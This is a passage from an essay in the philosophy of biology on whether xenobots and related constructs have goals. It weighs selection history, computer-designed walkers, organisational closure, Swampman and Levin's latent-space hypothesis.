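Speaking to Science News, Levin described xenobots' swimming in similar terms, as "life reusing what's at hand". But he pointed out that this reuse takes two or three days, whereas evolution might take hundreds of thousands of years to find a new use for a trait. Also, once feathers helped animals to fly, selection could improve them for flying, but it can't improve xenobots' cilia for swimming because xenobots pass on no genes. Exaptation therefore describes the reuse well, but it does not give the swimming a selected function.

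The other idea is developmental plasticity, the ability of one genome to produce different bodies in different conditions. Some water fleas grow protective helmets or spines when they detect chemicals from predators. Frog skin cells similarly form a flat covering on a tadpole and a free-swimming ball in a dish, with no change to their DNA. Levin's explanation in the 2022 essay is that signals from other cells normally keep skin cells in a flat layer, and that the researchers removed those signals.

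The water flea's response has a selection history that the xenobot's lacks. Predators have threatened water fleas for a very long time, so selection could favour those that grew helmets when they needed them. Frog animal caps have not regularly had to survive apart from the rest of the embryo. Selection may have favoured some of the cells' responses, such as closing a wound, but not the switch from tadpole skin to swimming ball.

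The surroundings may also affect how long the cells keep their cilia. *Bidirectional multiciliated cell extrusion is controlled by Notch-driven basal extrusion* found that the flow over tadpole skin peaks four days after fertilisation and has almost stopped by day nine, as the skin loses its cilia. Yet Levin's team has kept a few well-fed xenobots active for more than 90 days, according to Quanta Magazine. If these were still swimming with cilia, something in the growing tadpole must normally cause the loss. That would fit plasticity well, but it would also show that the cells do not follow the same fixed schedule in every setting.

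### From beating cilia to a swimming body

The second premise is the one that the constructs really put to the test. For swimming, it makes a claim that researchers could check with measurements. Divide the surface of a spherical construct into N patches of equal area, and let u₁ be the velocity at which the cilia on the first patch drive water past the surface, u₂ the same for the second patch, and so on. Far from walls, a standard result for very small swimmers gives the velocity of the whole ball:

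U = −(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

The minus sign means that the ball moves in the opposite direction to the average flow past its surface.

The formula suggests that some swimming is almost unavoidable. If every patch drove water at the same speed u but in a random direction, the pushes would mostly cancel, but rarely completely, and the ball would typically move at about u/√N. With 100 patches, that is a tenth of the speed of the water at the ball's surface. A ball with more coordinated cilia would go faster.

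Xenobots seem to have some coordination. Levin told Quanta Magazine that a midline forms and that the cells on either side of it row in opposite directions. Tadpole cilia also point the right way by about 32 hours after fertilisation, but a tadpole has a head and a tail to give them a direction. According to the article, it isn't clear what decides where a xenobot's midline goes. So the second premise is better at explaining why a ciliated ball moves at all than why its movement is organised.

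An experimenter could hold a xenobot still, use tiny beads to measure the flow past each part of its surface, calculate the path it should take, then release it and compare its actual path. Boselli and colleagues found that a single local force accurately describes the flow around each bundle of cilia in frog embryos, which should make the calculation easier. If the paths matched, the layout of the cilia would explain the swimming, though biologists would still have to explain the layout. If the xenobot repeatedly left the calculated path near a particle, its cilia might be responding to the particle, but the experimenter would first have to rule out the particle's effect on the water.

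According to The Scientist's *Neurobots*, the cells implanted in neurobots became electrically active neurons with the usual branches, but their arrangement differed in every neurobot. This view roughly predicts that result, because selection shaped how frog cells become neurons but never shaped a nervous system for a neurobot. However, the researchers implanted the cells by hand, so some of the variation may come from where the cells started.

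### Unpredicted and unexplained

Levin thinks this kind of explanation leaves out something important. He told Thought Economics that biologists usually explain an animal's features by matching them to past environments, which killed off whatever did not fit. Xenobots have no such history to match. Selection for making a good frog does not explain which other bodies frog cells will make. He also asks of the constructs, "when did we pay for this?", because a competent system normally takes effort to code, train or evolve.

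He is right, in the 2022 essay, that the forms and behaviours of xenobots were not obvious from the frog genome. Nobody seems to have published a prediction that xenobots would gather loose cells into new xenobots. But known kinds of cause can explain an event that nobody predicted. Physicists cannot say exactly where lightning will strike next, but they can explain a strike afterwards without a new kind of cause.

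Levin accepts much of this. He writes in the same essay that the constructs' capabilities are "explainable, after their discovery" as features such as cilia and adhesion proteins working in new ways through the laws of physics. He complains that biologists could not have worked this out beforehand.

Ordinary animals are unpredictable in the same way. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that biologists can't predict an animal's anatomy from its genome unless they compare it with genomes they already know. Even with the genomes of a frog and an axolotl (a kind of salamander), they can't tell whether an embryo made from both animals' cells will have legs. If failure to predict a body showed that selection had not shaped it, selection would not have shaped frogs either. The unpredictability of xenobots therefore shows how little biologists know about how cells build bodies, not that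 selection and physics are insufficient to explain the result.

The question of where the constructs' abilities came from has a similar answer. Selection in frogs produced the cilia, the adhesion and the wound healing over millions of years, and the researchers created the new setting when they cut the cells out. Some of the constructs' other behaviour comes from the shape of their bodies, just as a felled log rolls downhill because it is round, although selection never favoured trees for rolling. This explanation would be less convincing if the constructs solved difficult problems that frog cells had never faced, but nobody has shown that they do.

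A real weakness of the second view, though, is that it is easy to explain results afterwards. If the cut-out cells had spread into a flat sheet, its supporters could have said that skin is normally flat. They need to make predictions that could fail. Eva Jablonka, an evolutionary biologist at Tel Aviv University, came close in 2021, when she told Quanta Magazine that xenobots probably show the most basic way in which a clump of animal cells organises itself and that, if so, human cells should behave similarly. Anthrobots appeared two years later, but they are only modest support for the view, because Levin's team already had preliminary results from human cells when the article came out, and anyone who knew that airway cells have cilia might have guessed the same.

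Abilities with no obvious counterpart in the original tissue may offer a better test of the second view. In IAI TV's *Michael Levin*, Levin said that xenobots react to sound and that frog embryos do not. If the second view is right, that reaction must come from something the cells already had, and gene-expression data can help show whether it does.

Levin's objection is also partly right. Selection can explain why frog skin cells have cilia and stick together, but it can't by itself explain why separated cells form a swimming ball and not a flat sheet, because that difference never affected how many offspring a frog had. That explanation has to come from how cells push, pull and signal to one another. Levin goes further and looks for a source of form beyond both selection and physics, but a gap in the evolutionary explanation alone doesn't show that such a source exists.

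### Do the cells' functions add up to a goal?

Even if the argument explains everything the constructs do, it may not follow that they have goals. Each person leaving a stadium has the goal of getting home, but nobody has the goal of causing the jam at the exit. Similarly, each cell in a xenobot may be doing what selection favoured in its ancestors, while the swimming is only a result of what the cells do together.

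A frog's heart, lungs and skin work together to keep it alive because selection acted on whole frogs and kept the organs that helped them survive. Selection never acted on whole xenobots. According to the selected-effect theory, a xenobot's cilia still have the function of moving fluid over skin, and they still perform it, but that does not give the xenobot a goal of going anywhere. By the same theory, xenobots have no goal of making piles, since no frog's ancestors are known to have survived because their skin swept loose cells together.

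Levin suggests that cells inherit a more general ability to solve problems. He told Pioneer Works that evolution produces "problem-solving machines" rather than specific solutions to specific problems. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* likewise proposes that evolution learned to make cells that can live flat on a tadpole or form a free-moving body on their own. Selection plausibly favoured flexible cells, because embryos vary in size and suffer injuries, and cells that respond to their neighbours can cope with both. But selection could favour flexibility only for problems that frogs actually faced. The ability to form a swimming ball may be a by-product of that flexibility, as the heart's thump is a by-product of pumping.

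Levin also told Thought Economics that a single cell has only modest goals, such as keeping its acidity steady, and that electrical signals bind cells into groups with much bigger ones. In his example, a salamander loses a leg, and its cells regrow the correct limb and then stop. But salamanders that regrow legs have a long history of selection, so the example doesn't show that a group of cells can acquire a goal without one. To establish this for xenobots, researchers would have to find electrical signals that represent some state of the whole body and show that the body corrects departures from that state.

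Healing is the best candidate for an inherited goal. Closing a wound takes many cells, and frogs whose skin closed wounds well were more likely to survive, so selection could favour wound closure as an ability of the whole tissue. A xenobot's skin could therefore have inherited the goal of closing gaps. This would be a goal of the skin, though, and it could conflict with the shape that makes a xenobot good at a task. For example, skin sealed the narrow notches in the carved walkers, and it would probably also seal the mouth of a C-shaped xenobot if a researcher carved the mouth too narrow.

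## Third view: goals from design and simulated selection

Computer searches produced the C shape of some xenobots and the placement of heart muscle in the 2020 walkers. Nothing in the history of frog skin explains these features, and Levin treats the searches as a kind of ancestry. In *Self-healing “Xenobots” mean a future with living machines*, the journalist Funk quotes him as saying that the first xenobots "had an evolutionary history, it just wasn't on Earth". Levin explained that this history took place in a virtual world that Bongard had programmed.

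If Levin is right, the walkers do have a selection history, and the claim that these bodies had neither selection nor design is false for them. The argument has five steps:

1. A program scored simulated bodies on how far they travelled, deleted weak ones and copied strong ones with changes.
2. The winning shape survived because simulated bodies with that shape had travelled far.
3. The team built the living walkers to that shape, so they have it for the same reason.
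4. On the selected-effect theory, a trait's function is the past effect for which selection kept it.
5. So the function of the walkers' shape is to move them.

The first step only describes the program, but critics have questioned whether what follows is real selection, whether a carved construct inherits anything from a simulated one, and whose purpose the walking serves.

### Selection without bodies

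The search at most simulated selection. It kept and deleted descriptions of bodies rather than physical bodies, and a simulated walk was a calculated change of position with no physical movement. Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, concludes that evolutionary algorithms could not give virtual entities selected-effect functions. In her view, a virtual entity survives because it meets a criterion the programmer set, not because some effect of the trait helped its type persist.

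But these two explanations are compatible. The programmer selected for distance, and a simulated body scored well because of what its shape did. If its muscle had been in the wrong place, the body would have scored badly and the program would probably have deleted it. Popa herself discusses the philosopher Justin Garson's broad version of the selected-effect theory, which requires only that a trait did something that let it persist better than an alternative in the same population. The simulated shapes seem to qualify, although Garson limits his theory to biological functions and treats artefacts separately.

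A more serious problem is that the walkers' simulated ancestors never physically moved, whereas ancestral hearts really pumped blood. A wing chosen with a computer model is for lift, even though the model never held up an aeroplane, but engineers build the wing because they trust the model, and their trust connects the calculated lift to the real lift. Similarly, the simulated distances explain the living walkers only because the team expected frog tissue to behave roughly like the simulated cubes. A machine that automatically built every winning design would change little, since somebody would have set it up with the same expectation. The simulated history therefore bears on the living walkers only through the designers' intentions.

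Living tissue did have some influence on the search. According to GESDA's *Xenobots and computer-designed organisms*, Blackiston's early handmade constructs helped the team work out how to simulate such bodies. Kriegman and colleagues also describe feeding the behaviour of living constructs back into the program as constraints on later designs. In practice, the team mainly changed the simulated world, and tested the movement of only one design. Suppose a laboratory built 20 designs, rebuilt the ones that walked furthest in the dish and dropped the rest. Later walkers would then exist because earlier living walkers had walked, so their selection history would be based on real rather than calculated movement.

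### Inheriting a shape through a surgeon

In *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, the philosopher Elselijn Kingma gives the best defence of inheritance. She argues that hypothetical organisms that engineers build from scratch could inherit traits without any biological material passing from one generation to the next, because the recipe could survive in academic papers, computer code and human minds.

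One of her examples is the seedless watermelon. Growers produce it by crossing two parental lines that both have seeds, so no seedless melon is the parent of another. Yet growers keep making the cross because people liked earlier seedless melons. Soldier ants are an example that doesn't involve humans. They don't produce the next generation of soldiers, but successful soldiers help their queen produce it.

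By this standard, a biologist can carve the walkers by hand as long as they have their shape because the winning design had it. They do, at least roughly. The measured mismatch between construct and design was large, but most of the walkers still went in the predicted direction. They inherited little from the design beyond the layout of their tissues. In *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarize a talk by Bongard and note that his method relies on machinery that the cells had already evolved. A walker therefore has two histories, since selection in frogs explains why its heart muscle contracts and the search explains why that muscle is where it is.

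Kingma's examples don't solve the problem of the missing movement, however, because earlier watermelons were actually seedless and earlier soldier ants actually fought. The research she describes on how engineers work is closer to the walkers' case. Engineers copy, vary and select ideas for artefacts as well as physical prototypes, so a design can have a history of selection before anyone builds it.

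That sounds like a machine's history, but Kingma argues that biological and engineering functions lie on a continuum, and that theories of function could drop the word "natural" from "natural selection". *Organism and Artifact Proper Functions in Paley Organisms*, however, argues that theories based on a thing's history cannot adequately explain the functions of "Paley organisms", which are living systems that come from intelligent design instead of natural selection. Xenobots are only partly like Paley organisms, since nobody designed their cells.

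### Whose purpose is the walking?

Popa's main argument is that artificial life differs in kind from ordinary organisms, because we can't explain what it does without mentioning what the researchers wanted when they chose the score. Biologists can explain an organism's behaviour by its evolutionary history, without mentioning anyone's intentions. If artificial life were autonomous in the same way and differed only in degree, she thinks, similar explanations should work for it too. She concludes that artificial life works more like an extension of human agency.

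One of Popa's examples is a 1991 program by Karl Sims that bred images. A person picked the pictures they found attractive or interesting, and the program made the next generation from those. Nobody picked individual xenobot designs during the search, but Popa points out that somebody still has to decide what an automatic search should look for. The xenobot team did this by specifying a "desired behavior".

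Kingma's dairy cows are a good test of this argument. Farmers have bred Holstein cows to produce far more milk than a calf needs. Kingma says the biological function of the extra milk is to attract human protection, much as nectar attracts bees. She adds that we could equally say cows domesticated humans, since adult humans evolved the ability to digest milk. Popa replies that the two stories differ because farmers, unlike cows, have intentions. She also points out that farmers work with traits natural selection has already shaped. But so did the team that made the walkers, since natural selection also shaped heart muscle.

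An organism can have a goal of its own even when a person set the criterion for selecting it. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd because they wanted help with their sheep, but a sheepdog that changes course to follow a straying ewe is also pursuing its own goal, because breeding shaped a brain that can track her. The walker search could not produce anything similar, since its cubes had no senses and the program could change only the body's layout. The human choice of score is not enough to show that the walkers have no goal of their own, but Popa is probably right that they have none, because the search had no parts from which to build one.

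*A Matter of Time* offers a more useful distinction. Designers normally fix a machine's sensors, its possible actions and its criteria for success, even if the machine learns. A biological robot would be different if its living material partly created or reorganised the system it uses to measure and control things. The walkers don't clearly meet this condition. Their heart cells synchronised their beats without instruction, but this gave the walkers no information about where they were going.

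It is also unclear which human purpose should count. Popa mentions the scientists' hopes of delivering drugs, cleaning up the environment and understanding life. Yet Blackiston and colleagues wrote in 2022 that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all". A walker isn't for delivering drugs just because its makers hope that some later construct will do so. The narrow purpose of travelling across a dish explains its shape.

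### Walking, which the program scored

Walking is the easiest case for the third view because the program scored designs by how far they moved. Every direction counted equally, and "forward" was just the direction this design happened to go, so the function of the walkers' shape is to carry them away from where they started.

If the walkers have this function, they can also fail at it. One of the six living constructs hardly moved when upright. On the third view it was defective, whereas a sceptic would say only that it moved less than the others. A walker that doesn't move when upside down is not defective on the third view, because the search did not score designs on how well they moved in that position. Similarly, a fish's gills are not defective just because they don't work on land.

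This is an advantage of the view, but it gives the walkers a function and not obviously a goal. If the selected-effect theory is extended from traits to ends, a walker has the end of travelling. A wind-up toy has the same end, since its maker chose the spring and legs for what they do, and neither has to correct its course to have that end.

### Steadying, which helped the score

Successful bodies in the search had shapes that turned randomly timed contractions into steady travel. Kriegman and colleagues call this a "side effect" of selection for movement, so it might seem to be a by-product, like the thump of the heart.

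The comparison is misleading because the thump did not help animals survive, while steadying the movement helped simulated bodies travel further and so was part of the reason the program copied them. Heart valves are a better comparison. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, and valves contribute by stopping blood from flowing backwards. Stopping the backflow is a function of the valves even though it is only a means to leaving offspring. Likewise, steadying the movement is a function of the walkers' shape, although it was never part of the score.

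This case does not clearly separate simulated selection from the designers' purposes. The search favoured shapes that could cope with noise, although the team had not put this in the score. But the team's robustness filter later ranked the winning designs on the same ability, so the team was deliberately looking for it by the time it chose a design to build.

The later ranking step may have mattered a great deal. According to the methods section of the 2020 paper, each lineage in the search received its own random timing, which all its descendants kept. A shape could therefore do well by suiting one pattern of contractions, without coping well with others. A figure caption suggests that the timing also varied between evaluations, so this is not certain. If the methods section is right, the ranking was responsible for much of the final shapes' general tolerance of noise. The ranking made no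 modified copies of the designs it favoured, so it would not be selection under a theory that requires reproduction, though it might be under Garson's broader requirement of better persistence.

The living walkers' heart cells beat together, so there was less noise for the shape to cancel. Cancelling noise could still be the shape's function, just as an umbrella is still for keeping off rain on a dry day. But that function explains why the team chose the shape better than it explains how the living walkers moved.

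### Gathering debris, which the program ignored

The walkers also swept particles into piles, but the third view gives much less reason to call this a goal. The program scored the walkers in a simulated world with a bare floor under water and nothing to gather, so gathering could not have raised any body's score, even indirectly. Some simulated walkers did make piles, but only after the search had produced those walkers.

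On this view, gathering debris is an accident of the walkers' design. That makes it harder to explain by simulated selection why xenobots seem purposeful, because making piles looks more purposeful than shuffling across a dish. Popa suggests that artificial life might teach us about biological autonomy if it could perform tasks completely different from those it was designed for. The walkers weren't designed to make piles, but a body that pushes blindly can make them, so an undesigned result is not enough to show that a construct has set a goal for itself.

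If a new search scored bodies on the piles they made, and a team built the winner, gathering would be that body's function. Two constructs could then make identical piles, one by accident and the other as its function. An experimenter could not tell which was which by watching the dish, because the difference would lie entirely in their past.

### Constructs that no program designed

Even if the argument succeeds for the walkers, it doesn't extend to most of the other constructs. The team simulated the 2021 swimmers only after they existed, to study how groups of them move particles, so the simulation cannot explain their form. Levin told Nautilus that skin cells put together in this way "spontaneously create a novel creature with repurposed machinery".

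The C-shaped xenobots are an exception, because a program scored their shape by how well it helped them replicate. But their offspring were spheres, so they did not inherit the selected shape. No program designed the anthrobots.

A supporter of the third view could fall back on a broader idea of design. Levin Lab's FAQ defines engineering to include any rational change to a natural system that alters what it does. With xenobots, the researchers removed the influence of the rest of the embryo. They also chose to start with ciliated cells because these could produce movement, which is easy to recognise and study.

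This view works fairly well for swimming. The swimmers exist partly because researchers wanted bodies that moved, and they do move, which is close to what Wright's formula for functions requires. The anthrobot team likewise removed the gel expecting the cilia to end up on the outside. On this account, both kinds of construct are for swimming in the same sense that windscreen wipers are for clearing water.

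But the lab's own explanation also weakens the fallback. The lab describes xenobot life as what skin cells do by default once other tissues stop suppressing it. If so, the researchers uncovered the form more than they designed it, because choosing the conditions in which something grows is not the same as designing it. In a passage on patents, the lab says that results with living material come partly from the inventor's method and partly from the inventor's discoveries about the material.

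The fallback needs evidence that researchers chose particular conditions for their effects. The walker team had this kind of evidence because it compared many designs and kept one that travelled well. A similar search could work with growing tissue. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, one participant suggested evolving the plan of development instead of the adult body. With anthrobots, a laboratory could vary the thickness of the medium and the starting number of cells, test the living results, and repeat the process with variations on the most successful recipe. It could give higher scores to anthrobots that returned to their course after a push, which would select for correction as well as movement. The search might still fail if no recipe the laboratory could make produced cells that could steer.

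The regrowth of neurons under the superbots shows the limit of the fallback most clearly. The researchers laid the superbots across a scratch to find out whether a bridge would start repair, so they had not chosen those conditions because they led to regrowth. If another laboratory now used superbots because the first ones had worked, regrowth would become their function through use. A similar change happened to an old kitchen implement of Kingma's, which was nearly useless in the kitchen and which she now keeps in her car to scrape ice off the windows.

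## Fourth view: goals from present organisation

On some theories, whether something has a goal depends on what it does or how it works now, not on its past, including any natural selection or design. A xenobot could then have goals even though selection never acted on bodies like it. One such theory is based on behaviour and another on how a body maintains itself, and they often have different implications for which things have goals.

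### Steering by error

The feedback account comes from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They call active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition. A clock doesn't, because although somebody made it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, its movement isn't directed towards a final condition. A gun doesn't either, because it fires just as well at random as at a target.

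The torpedo has negative feedback, because its distance from the goal controls what it does next. Not every purposeful act needs feedback throughout. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. But Rosenblueth and colleagues think some signal from the goal is necessary at some time, and the frog sees the fly before it strikes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose by behaviour alone and deliberately leaves out internal organisation. History is irrelevant too, so a torpedo that came together by chance would have a goal if it corrected its course towards a target. By this standard, a xenobot's swimming is more like the running of a clock, which has no goal, since nobody has found a signal that steers the xenobot towards anything.

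### Parts and the body that maintains them

The organisational account starts inside the body. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, hold that a part has a function if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

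A heart meets all three. It keeps the rest of the body alive by pumping blood, and the rest of the body keeps the heart supplied and repaired. Mossio and colleagues call this circle organisational closure. A heart is there today partly because it was pumping yesterday, which satisfies Wright's formula without any appeal to ancestors.

Closure also determines a system's goals, which are the stable states in which it can go on existing. A torpedo does not survive hitting a ship, so it has a goal on the feedback account but not on this one. Conversely, if a xenobot's wound closes only because its cells are sticky, no error signal guides the healing, but closing the wound may still serve the goal of continuing to exist.

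Most organs have the same functions under the organisational account as under selected-effect theory. The two differ when what a part does has changed. Under the organisational account, an organ that has stopped doing what selection favoured it for no longer has a function, and a part that makes a new contribution has one straight away. Mossio and colleagues also allow that the thump of the heart, which has no function under selected-effect theory, could have a secondary one, because a doctor who hears it may keep the patient, and therefore the heart, alive.

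### Swampman and the xenobot

These theories disagree about a story that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into his exact physical double. The double, Swampman, has no ancestors and no maker, but he moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

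On selected-effect theory, Swampman's heart pumps blood but doesn't have the function of pumping blood. On the organisational account, it acquires that function almost at once, as soon as his body begins to maintain it. On the feedback account, he has a goal the first time he reaches for a glass and corrects his hand on the way. Many people find it absurd to deny that his heart is for pumping, since a doctor would treat it exactly as she would have treated Davidson's.

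Davidson was writing about thought, which he believed depends on history. He concluded that his double "can't recognize anything" because it has never encountered anything before. Other philosophers used the story to argue against theories that base mental representation on selection. According to *What really lives in the swamp*, they argue that Swampman has representations but no selection history.

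*On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014, first published in 1996) begins with Davidson's passage and then introduces a similar double formed by a cosmic accident. Millikan and Neander both reply that the theory is about real organisms, so an imaginary one can't refute it. Similarly, being able to imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes like water doesn't lead chemists to stop identifying water with H₂O. Millikan also argues that real members of a living kind resemble one another for a historical reason, whereas Swampman resembles humans only by luck.

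That is a good defence against fictional counterexamples, but it leaves the theory open to real ones. *Functions and mental representation* discusses a variation on Swampman based on current knowledge of genetics. A xenobot looks like another candidate, because it exists and no ancestor had its body.

The xenobot is an impure case, however, because it lacks a selection history only as a whole body, while Swampman has none at any level. A selected-effect theorist can therefore say what its cilia are for and deny only that the whole body has an end. Xenobots also resemble one another because researchers make them from the same kind of cell in the same way, not by luck, so Millikan's point about resemblance doesn't exclude them as it excludes Swampman.

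A xenobot would force a choice between the theories only if one of its parts kept it alive by doing something that selection never favoured that part for. Swimming through open water is the obvious candidate.

### What keeps a xenobot alive

Mossio and colleagues wrote before xenobots existed, but their first two conditions are easy to apply:

| Feature | Does it help maintain the body? | Does the body produce or maintain it? | Result |
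|---|---|---|---|
| Outer skin | Yes, it encloses the body and closes wounds | Yes | Function |
| Salt-regulating cells | Probably, especially in fresh water | Yes | Probably a function |
| Yolk | Yes, it is the food supply | No, the mother frog made it | Useful, but no function |
| Heart muscle in the walkers | Not as far as anyone knows, and it uses energy | It maintains the muscle, but researchers put it there | Probably no function |
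| Cilia | Unclear | Yes | Undecided |

The conclusion about yolk follows from Mossio and colleagues' distinction between useful and functional things. Oxygen and food help to maintain an animal, but they are useful rather than functional because the animal doesn't produce them. A xenobot probably meets the third condition, since the cell types in its skin do different jobs.

A xenobot in plain water doesn't feed, and it dies within days or weeks. That alone doesn't rule out its having goals. Adult mayflies don't feed either and live for a few days at most, yet their organs have functions.

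It is harder to tell whether the ball maintains its cells or whether each cell maintains itself next to the others. Mossio and colleagues use a single cell as an example of a closed, differentiated system. If loose frog cells lived as long as the same kind of cells in a xenobot, the goal of staying alive might belong to the cells and not to the ball. An experimenter could take cells from one embryo, assemble half into balls, keep the other half too far apart to stick together, and compare how long they survive. If the assembled cells lived much longer, that would be evidence that the ball helps keep its cells alive.

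### Does swimming help?

The flow over a tadpole's skin helps it get oxygen, and swimming might do the same for a xenobot by bringing fresh water to its surface. In still water, far from any wall, the oxygen level at the surface of a ball is lower than in the surrounding water by

shortfall = QR² / 3D

Here Q is how much oxygen each unit of volume uses per second, R is the ball's radius and D measures how quickly oxygen diffuses through water. A ball half as wide has a quarter of the shortfall, so small xenobots have much less to gain from stirring. If swimming helps by supplying oxygen, stopping the cilia should shorten the lives of large xenobots more than those of small ones.

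The limited evidence suggests that xenobots can survive without swimming. The 2020 walkers, which had no cilia, lived about as long as the 2021 swimmers, though the comparison is rough because the walkers were larger and contained muscle. Beating cilia also use energy, so swimming might shorten a xenobot's life by using up its yolk faster.

Cilia could still have a function even if a xenobot can survive without them. People can live without sight, but Mossio and colleagues say that eyes still have a function, because a sighted person's way of staying alive depends on them. Similarly, swimming has a function only if some part of the xenobot's upkeep depends on it. In plain water, swimming can't help the xenobot find food. In the sugar-rich medium that keeps xenobots alive for months, movement might bring nutrients to the skin, so whether swimming has a function could depend on the medium.

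The account looks too permissive because a xenobot could also acquire a function in an easier way. If a laboratory feeds the xenobots that swim and throws away the rest, swimming helps keep a xenobot alive, just as the thump of a heart helps keep a patient alive. Swimming could then count as a secondary function for the same reason.

Piling up grains is not known to help maintain a xenobot. Building new xenobots doesn't maintain the builder either, but the organisational account may still be able to give reproduction a function. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function for the individual, and suggest that individuals are parts of a larger system that lasts for generations. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) discusses functions of this sort. Xenobots fit the idea badly because their lines soon die out and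 depend on frog embryos throughout. The organisational account therefore supports a goal of staying alive much better than a goal of travelling, piling up grains or reproducing.

### A stress test for a theory of agency

*A Matter of Time*, which Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson of Binghamton University published in June 2026, builds on the organisational tradition. It treats xenobots as "stress tests" for a theory of agency, not as decisive evidence for one, and reports no new experiments on them. The paper separates four conditions that people often run together:

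- Autonomy means that a system regenerates the structures that channel its own processes, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- Goal-directedness means that it tends towards states that keep it viable.
- Agency means that something inside the system anticipates possible futures and changes how it deals with its surroundings.
- Open-endedness means that it can acquire new ways of sensing and acting, and so change what matters to it.

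López-Díaz and Gershenson write that a xenobot may show goal-directedness if it preserves a stable shape or pattern of behaviour when disturbed. This criterion is looser than their general definition, which excludes "mere relaxation to equilibrium". A clump of sticky cells that rounds off after a cut may only be relaxing to equilibrium. To establish that a xenobot meets the stricter definition, an experimenter would have to show that its recovery favours states that keep it alive.

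They also propose several measurements, one of which estimates how far a system makes its own links between signals and responses:

score = (W₁a₁b₁ + W₂a₂b₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Each W measures how much one link matters to survival. The value of a is 1 if the system itself maintains the link and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if disturbing the link disrupts the response and 0 otherwise. A machine whose designers supplied all the links scores 0.

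Serotonin from some of a xenobot's skin cells probably affects how its cilia beat, and this link might qualify. The xenobot grows both kinds of cell, so a would be 1, and if blocking the serotonin slowed the cilia, b would be 1 too. But W depends on whether faster swimming helps the xenobot survive. If it doesn't, W is 0 and the link adds nothing to the score.

The evidence for agency would have to be stronger. Knowing some internal state would have to improve predictions of whether the xenobot stays viable, even when its surroundings and reactions are already known. Disrupting that state would also have to do more harm than general damage does to the actions that keep the xenobot viable. An experimenter might start with the calcium pulses that appear in xenobots when a neighbour is pinched, but nobody has shown that those pulses guide any action.

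### The candle flame

The main objection to the organisational account is that self-maintenance is too common. A candle flame keeps itself burning because its heat vaporises wax, draws in fresh air and keeps the temperature high enough for combustion. If self-maintenance is enough for a goal, the flame has the goal of burning.

*Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* (Rider 2024) discusses other examples from the philosopher Justin Garson. A gas leak in a laboratory can persist because it knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. Panic attacks make further attacks more likely, so panic disorder also helps to maintain itself, even though it is a disorder.

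Mossio and colleagues reply that no part of a flame has a function because a flame isn't differentiated. Everything in it contributes to a single pattern, so no part has a distinct role. This reply works for functions but not for goals, because they derive goals from closure alone and accept that a flame has closure. They therefore seem committed to saying that a flame has a goal in some minimal sense.

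Later versions of the theory are stricter. Rider says Mossio and his collaborators came to distinguish closure from a mere cycle. Billiard balls on a frictionless table could keep one another moving forever, but they would not make or repair any balls. The gas leak seems to be such a cycle. A panic disorder belongs to a larger closed system, the person, so its effect on the person matters, not whether it perpetuates itself.

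*A Matter of Time* likewise denies that a flame is autonomous, because the flame doesn't produce or repair the structures that sustain it, and instead burns up its wick and wax. Living cells replace their own worn-out proteins, and a xenobot can reseal its skin, so by this test it has a much better claim to autonomy than a flame does.

Rider prefers to defend closure as a general model for guiding research, such as work on how breast tissue grows in culture, and argues that counterexamples don't count against it because every model simplifies. That may be the best way for biologists to use the idea. But if closure is only a useful simplification, finding that it fits a xenobot doesn't settle whether the xenobot has a goal.

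The stricter test excludes flames, but it may let in any piece of living tissue that can maintain itself for a while. Rider quotes Maël Montévil and Mossio's principle that a subsystem of a larger closed system does not have closure itself. On that principle, skin on a frog embryo serves the embryo's goals and has none of its own. If the same skin can maintain itself in a dish, it acquires a goal when a researcher cuts it off, before it has grown any cilia or begun to swim.

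## Fifth view: a latent space of patterns

On the organisational account, a state is one of a body's goals if the body can go on existing in it. But frog skin cells could presumably survive in several arrangements, and the account doesn't explain why they arrive at one rather than another. Biologists usually attribute an animal's set points, the values its body works to maintain, to selection. In *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, a discussion with the philosopher, Levin asks where the set points of xenobots and anthrobots come from, since selection never acted on such bodies. He answers that they come from a structured, non-physical "latent space" of patterns.

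### The proposal and its two versions

Levin first set out the idea in a preprint, *Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2025), and published a revised article with the same main title in the journal *Philosophies* in September 2026. In the article, Levin (2026) puts forward three hypotheses:

1. The patterns range from static ones, such as the truths that mathematicians study, to active ones, some of which are kinds of mind.
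2. A mind stands to its body as a mathematical fact stands to the physical events it shapes.
3. Machines receive patterns from the space too, as living things do.

Alfred North Whitehead used "ingression" to mean the way a possibility becomes part of an actual event. In Levin's version, a body is an interface, and its make-up determines which patterns can act through it. He suggests in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* that some patterns are ways of behaving and others are "homeostatic setpoints (goal states)". On this view, a xenobot could have a goal that neither selection nor a designer gave it.

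He also thinks that minds are patterns, and that "we are the patterns" looking out through physical bodies. If so, a xenobot's goals strictly belong to a pattern and not to the ball of cells. This makes minds hard to count. Twelve nearly identical xenobots might each express a different pattern or all express the same one, and a biologist watching them could not tell which.

The abstract of the 2025 *Ingressing Minds* preprint refers to a "Platonic space" and calls bodies "pointers" into it. The abstract of the 2026 version uses neither expression and uses the term "latent space". Levin told Resnik that the word "Platonic" makes people think of things he isn't claiming. The metaphysics is no weaker, though, because the subtitle now includes "Non-Physical". The claim about machines is bolder, because it now covers all physical constructs, whereas the 2025 abstract said that evolution, bioengineering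 "and possibly AI" produced pointers.

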